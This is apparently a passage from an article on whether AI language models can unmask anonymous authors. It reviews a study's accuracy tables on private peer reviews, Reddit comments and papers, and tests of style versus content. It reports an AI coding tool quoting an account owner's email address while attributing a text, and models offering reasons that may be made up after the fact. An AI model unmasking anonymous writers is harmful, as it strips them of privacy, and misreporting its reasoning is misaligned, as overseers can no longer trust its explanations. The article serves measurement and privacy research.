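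People are also more likely to report successes than failures, which is a good reason not to estimate a success rate from their reports. One sceptic suggested that a thousand people might try the test each week, and that the ten who succeed announce the end of anonymity while the other 990 say nothing. Readers would then see only successes from a model that succeeds 1% of the time. Even a few successes still suggest that the model can sometimes identify an obscure writer, because a random guess would name the right one far less than 1% of the time.

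### Refusal and inability

Anthropic's next model, Opus 4.8, refused much more often when Stevens asked it to name an author. When it did guess, it never named him. Some users suspected that Anthropic had trained the model to hide what it knew. Others pointed out that it also did worse than Opus 4.7 on some unrelated benchmarks. One writer had to press Opus 4.8 over four turns before it guessed, and his name wasn't among its first 20 guesses, although Opus 4.7 had named him from the same text. But Opus 4.8 had named him from 500 words of an unpublished post, so it hadn't lost the ability completely.

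A model's refusal to do a task, or its statement that it can't, is poor evidence of inability. *Truesight*, a proposal for a benchmark that nobody had yet built, suggests making the model choose from a list of candidates, or comparing the probabilities it assigns to each name. Either method should reduce the effect of unwillingness, but choosing among 20 people is much easier than naming one without a list, so a high score wouldn't show that the model can do what Piper describes.

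*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, November 2026) shows how much refusals can matter. The researchers gave Claude Fable 5.2 the same 500 Reddit comments in four ways. They used two prompts, a one-line question and a detailed request for evidence and a best guess, and sent each through both the API and Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In Claude Code they replaced the system prompt with their own, switched off all tools and removed the account's email address.

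| Prompt and route | Named somebody | Named the right user | Refused | Said it couldn't tell |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detailed prompt, API | 480 | 181 | 16 | 2 |
| Detailed prompt, Claude Code | 291 | 145 | 199 | 9 |
| Simple question, API | 296 | 157 | 77 | 126 |
| Simple question, Claude Code | 34 | 22 | 443 | 23 |

(In some rows, the numbers named, refused and unable to tell add up to slightly less than 500, because the provider or a safety filter blocked a few requests.)

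The model named the right author 4% of the time when asked the simple question through Claude Code, and 36% of the time when given the detailed prompt through the API. The model and the comments were the same, so most of the difference must come from its willingness to answer. When it refused, it usually cited the harm of naming the wrong person. Refusals removed a larger share of the wrong guesses than of the right ones, since 65% of the names it gave were correct in the most cautious condition, compared with 38% in the least cautious.

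### Unpublished peer reviews

In their main tests, Desai and colleagues gave the models the detailed prompt but no internet access, list of candidates or writing samples. The largest set of texts came from the 2020 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), where 3,342 people had written 15,136 anonymous reviews of submitted papers. Hal Daumé III, one of the researchers and a former co-chair of the conference's programme, had an ethics board's approval to study the reviews and ran these experiments himself. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had been public, so the models can't have memorised the answers.

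A second private set contained 398 reviews by six people, four of whom co-wrote the study. The other four sets contained texts that appeared online after Opus 5.5 came out on 22 September 2026. The table gives the percentage of texts for which each model named the right person. For research papers, naming any one of the authors counted as correct.

| Texts | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6.1 Sol | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
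| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ICML 2020 reviews (15,136) | 55% | 49% | 38% | 22% | 5% |
| Other private reviews (398) | 56% | 41% | 41% | 9% | 3% |
| Signed journal reviews (1,559) | 21% | 15% | 17% | 13% | 6% |
| Research papers (120) | 46% | 35% | 32% | 23% | 8% |
| Stories (206) | 32% | 20% | 19% | 23% | 2% |
| Reddit comments (1,258) | 31% | 17% | 10% | 5% | 5% |

The low figures for journal reviews are partly due to reviewers who used AI. The detection program Pangram labelled 770 of the 1,559 reviews as AI-written. Fable 5.2 named the reviewer for 3.5% of those and 39% of the rest.

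Contamination is slightly harder to rule out for Fable 5.2 on the recent texts, because Anthropic released the model about ten days after the researchers finished collecting them. Its stated knowledge cutoff is June 2026, but later stages of training can include newer material. Opus 5.5 doesn't have this problem, and neither do the ICML reviews.

These results rule out most of the explanations that Piper's readers had raised. The researchers counted every text, so they weren't reporting only successes. All of the results in the table came through an API, so the models had no account details to work from. (In an early trial through Claude Code, the tool quoted the account owner's email address while attributing a text he had written.) And guessing famous names would rarely work on the ICML reviews. The average reviewer wrote between four and five of them, so a model that divided its guesses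 among 20 famous reviewers could be right on at most about 90 of the 15,136, or 0.6%, if each had written an average number.

The models' stated confidence is also evidence that they don't guess names at random. On the public texts, Fable 5.2 gave a confidence of at least 25% for a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were right. Its overall accuracy was also stable, staying between 29.9% and 31.1% in five runs on the Reddit comments. It named the right author in every run for about 25% of the comments and in no run for 63%.

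The researchers accepted abbreviated first names and missing middle names, and requiring an exact match would lower the 55% to 50%. More importantly, the rate is for people who review for a major machine-learning conference, nearly all of whom probably have papers online. On Reddit, Fable 5.2 named 26% of 860 users from at least one comment.

### How familiar the author is

In separate requests, Desai and colleagues gave the models only a name and asked them to rate their familiarity with that person from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 named none of the ICML reviewers it had rated 0, but correctly named the reviewer for 76% of the reviews by those it had rated 3. On Reddit, Opus 5.5 named the author of 44% of comments by users with an average rating of at least 1.5, compared with 4% of comments by other users. Piper likewise failed to get her less public friends named.

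Gemini 4 Argon's ratings also predicted whether Opus 5.5 could name a story's author. Opus 5.5 did so for 56% of stories by writers Gemini had rated as familiar, and for less than 1% of the rest. The ratings probably reflect how much writing by or about a person was in both models' training data. They aren't just a sign of how freely one model uses a particular name.

More reasoning helped most with people who were slightly familiar to the models. For Reddit users in this group, Fable 5.2's accuracy rose from 8% at its lowest reasoning setting to 38% at its highest, while for very familiar users it stayed at around 90%. A failure at the usual setting therefore doesn't show that the model lacks the information it needs.

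A model can't name someone it has never heard of, whatever method it uses, so it would do better with familiar researchers even if it knew only which subjects each of them works on. The ratings therefore don't help to separate style from subject matter, and these results don't show that models know how familiar people write.

### Guessing from the subject alone

Desai and colleagues tried three ways to find out which features reveal a text's author. They didn't use the ICML reviews for any of them, because that would have required a change to their ethics approval. The results therefore bear only indirectly on the 55%.

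The first test was a partial-input baseline. The researchers took 34 recent papers on language technology that Pangram had labelled human-written and asked Opus 5.5 to name one junior and one senior author for each.

| What Opus 5.5 received | What it was asked | Papers for which it named an author |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Five keywords | Who works on this problem? | 12% |
| Title and abstract | Who works on this problem? | 53% |
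| Full main text | Who wrote this? | 76% |

The title and abstract were enough to name the authors for half of the papers, so Desai and colleagues overstate the result when they conclude that the full text is necessary. With only 34 papers, the margins of error are also wide, with 95% intervals from about 37% to 69% for the abstract and from 60% to 88% for the full text.

The questions also differ. In the first two rows, the prompt told the model that it was not being asked who wrote the paper. Someone asked to name a researcher who works on a problem might reasonably choose the most prominent one, not the person most likely to have written this paper. Asking "Who wrote this?" about the abstract too would show how much of the gap comes from the difference in questions.

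The gap wouldn't measure style even if the questions had been the same. A full paper contains thousands more words in the authors' style, but it also describes their methods and discusses the earlier work they build on. The researchers removed names, affiliations and the reference list, but left the citations in the text. The abstract also contains some of the authors' style as well as their topic, so only the keywords, of the three inputs, are nearly free of style.

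The same test on journal reviews is larger and a little cleaner. Opus 5.5 named the reviewer in 28% of 789 cases when given the review, but in 2% when given the title and abstract of the paper under review, which someone else had written. The difference shows that the model isn't merely guessing a prominent expert on the paper's subject. It may still recognise reviewers from their objections or from remarks about their own field.

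### Reviewers who cite themselves

Reviewers sometimes tell authors to cite the reviewer's own work, and 106 of the 1,559 journal reviews did this. Fable 5.2 correctly named the reviewer for 80% of these reviews and 17% of the others. Because so few reviews contained such a request, roughly three-quarters of Fable 5.2's correct answers still came from reviews without one.

This comparison uses different reviews by different people in each group, so it isn't an ablation. Reviewers who cite themselves may be better known, and they seem to have used AI less. By Desai and colleagues' counts, Pangram labelled about half of the reviews without a self-citation as AI-written, but only a fifth of those with one. Leaving out the AI-written reviews raises Gemini 4 Argon's accuracy on reviews without a self-citation from 12.5% to 24.6%. Its accuracy on reviews with a self-citation was 76%, so most of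 the gap remains.

A tester could measure how much a self-citation contributes by deleting it from the review and running the model again. Deleting a different citation from the same review would be a useful control. The tester would learn little about style from either result, since a review without self-citations still has plenty of other content the model could use.

### Paraphrasing

In the third test, Gemini 4 Argon rewrote each text twice, with instructions to make the author's style harder to recognise without changing the meaning. The last column is the average for the two rewrites.

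| Texts | Model naming the author | Original | Rewritten |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Private reviews | Opus 5.5 | 41% | 16% |
| Private reviews | Gemini 4 Argon | 41% | 15% |
| Journal reviews | Opus 5.5 | 21% | 15% |
| Reddit comments | Opus 5.5 | 17% | 10% |
| Stories | Gemini 4 Argon | 19% | 16% |
| Research papers | Opus 5.5 | 35% | 31% |

Style may account for more than half of the models' success on the private reviews and very little of it on papers, but this is uncertain because paraphrasing can change much more than style. A rewrite can turn a precise technical objection into a vague one or leave out an aside about the reviewer's own work. It can also replace a specialist term that only a few people use, and it isn't clear whether such a term counts as style or content.

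Rewriting also makes the text read as if an AI wrote it. A model that recognises AI prose might then have trouble naming a human author even when every fact is still there. Both of these effects would make style seem more important than it is. But a careful paraphrase keeps the order of the author's points, and perhaps the jokes, so some of what most people would call style survives.

A useful control would have the same model rewrite the texts while trying to preserve each author's style. If accuracy fell nearly as far, the drop would come from rewriting in general. People could also compare each original with its rewrite and mark any claims that changed or disappeared.

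The private reviews are also an unusual sample. Six people wrote all 398, so the large fall could depend on the habits of one or two of them and may not hold for the 3,342 ICML reviewers.

### Whether the explanations are true

The models also gave reasons for their answers. For a signed review in a *Nature* journal, Fable 5.2 named the reviewer correctly and gave three deciding clues: the reviewer claimed to be mainly a researcher on wellbeing, took a specialist's view of the link between income and happiness, and wrote British English with slightly non-native syntax.

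Piper found the explanations much less convincing. Claude's explanation for naming her was that effective altruists, who aim to do good efficiently, famously love the film she had reviewed, a claim she doubts. ChatGPT's explanation was that the essay she wrote as a teenager was clearly by someone who would grow up to explain complex policy ideas. She thinks models make up such reasons after choosing a name.

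Desai and colleagues checked whether the explanations were factual. They took four models' explanations for 2,000 of the ICML reviews and had Argon look up the claims it could check outside the review, such as what a researcher had published. Argon found support for 95.9% of the 5,414 claims it could assess. However, it was checking some of its own claims, and the four models didn't include Fable 5.2.

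Even a perfect score wouldn't show that the model used a fact to reach the name. Once a model has arrived at a researcher, it can easily list true facts about that person that match the text. Consistent explanations don't show this either. When Opus 5.5 repeatedly explained its answers to the same texts, it mostly cited the same evidence, but this may only reflect a consistent standard for what counts as good evidence.

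Editing the feature that the model cites is a better test. The first of two small examples comes from another part of the same study, in which models judged whether a person or an AI had written a text. Nearly a tenth of Opus 5.5's explanations for fully human texts used a date as evidence that the text was older than language models. The researchers changed every year in 190 dated documents to 2026. At most four of Opus 5.5's verdicts on the prose changed, no more than when they reran the original documents, so the date seldom decided the answer. With DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the same edit changed 30 verdicts about whether the ideas were human.

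The other example comes from Järviniemi, who gave Opus 4.7 a text about building a program to play Goofspiel, a card game. The model named him as the author, sometimes adding that it recalled his writing about the game. When he removed the paragraph that identified Goofspiel, it still named him six times out of six. It therefore didn't need to recall his writing about Goofspiel to name him, though it may have done so when the paragraph was there.

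### Editing style or content

Järviniemi also shortened an essay from the end, a little at a time. When he removed one sentence, Opus 4.7 went from six correct answers in 12 attempts to none. In that sentence, he said he was holding back a view because he was anxious that others would dismiss it as not objective. He takes the result as a sign that the model uses style, because the sentence adds little about the essay's subject. But the sentence has a distinctive attitude as well as distinctive syntax, and removing it takes away both. He could have separated the two by putting the same thought in plainer words, or by using the same construction to express a different thought.

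Translating a text changes nearly all its wording but keeps its content. Järviniemi wrote an unusual proof of Pythagoras's theorem in Finnish, and Opus named him as the author in five of six attempts. He was still its top guess after the proof was translated into English, so the model evidently didn't need his Finnish phrasing. He thinks it identified him largely from the style of competition mathematics, since he is one of the better-known Finnish competitors.

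Changing a single fact does the reverse, because the style stays the same. An Estonian reader ran a similar experiment with his own messages. When he replaced a reference to Estonia with one to Finland, Opus 4.7's ten guesses split evenly between him and Järviniemi. The edited word contained no information about anyone's style, so the model was using content. All of these tests covered only one or two people, with few attempts. They show that Opus 4.7 could use content, but not that it used only content.

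The best evidence that models can identify an author by something other than topic comes from AI-written texts. Desai and colleagues had 34 models write stories, news articles and opinion pieces from the same 75 prompts, then asked which company's model had written each one. Fable 5.2 chose the right company for 971 of 973 texts by models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. It couldn't have relied on topic, because every model had written about the same ones. Some of the clues still came from content, such as the few names that Gemini reuses for invented people. Telling a few companies apart is also much easier than identifying one person among all writers.

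### Separating style from subject

No experiment has yet done the same with human authors, who choose what they write about. In a crossed design, like the one that separated a prompt's purpose from its format, writers would swap subjects. Suppose Anna usually writes about housing policy and Ben about chess, and a model has been trained on many texts by each.

| New text | If the model relies on subject | If it relies on style | If it needs both to match |
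| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anna on housing | Anna | Anna | Anna |
| Anna on chess | Ben | Anna | Neither |
| Ben on housing | Anna | Ben | Neither |
| Ben on chess | Ben | Ben | Ben |

The first and last rows resemble nearly all of the evidence so far, and every explanation predicts the same answers for them. The middle rows are the synthetic probes. Results with real writers would probably be mixed. If the model named the actual writer for 30% of the swapped texts and the subject's usual writer for 40%, it would be using both kinds of information, and its answers would more often follow the subject when the two conflict.

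The wrong names the model gives are stronger evidence than the fall in accuracy. Anna may write stiffly about chess because she knows little about it, so the model could fail to identify her even if it relied entirely on style. But nothing would lead it to answer "Ben" unless the subject was influencing it. To reduce the effect of Anna's unfamiliarity with chess, the testers could give both writers the same outline and facts. One of the datasets in Desai and colleagues' study already contains stories that people wrote in their own words from a model's ideas.

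The experiment would need a few dozen writers with plenty of public work. It would also need some with almost none, to see how often the model wrongly names a famous writer. The testers should remove self-citations and personal details, run each text several times through an API with an empty system prompt, and decide in advance to publish every result. They should ask for a name both with and without a list of candidates, and count refusals separately.

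People who want to stay anonymous would benefit from knowing whether models recognise authors mainly by their style or by what they know and care about. If it is mainly style, having another program rewrite a text should protect its author fairly well. Otherwise, the author would have to leave out the things they wanted to say.
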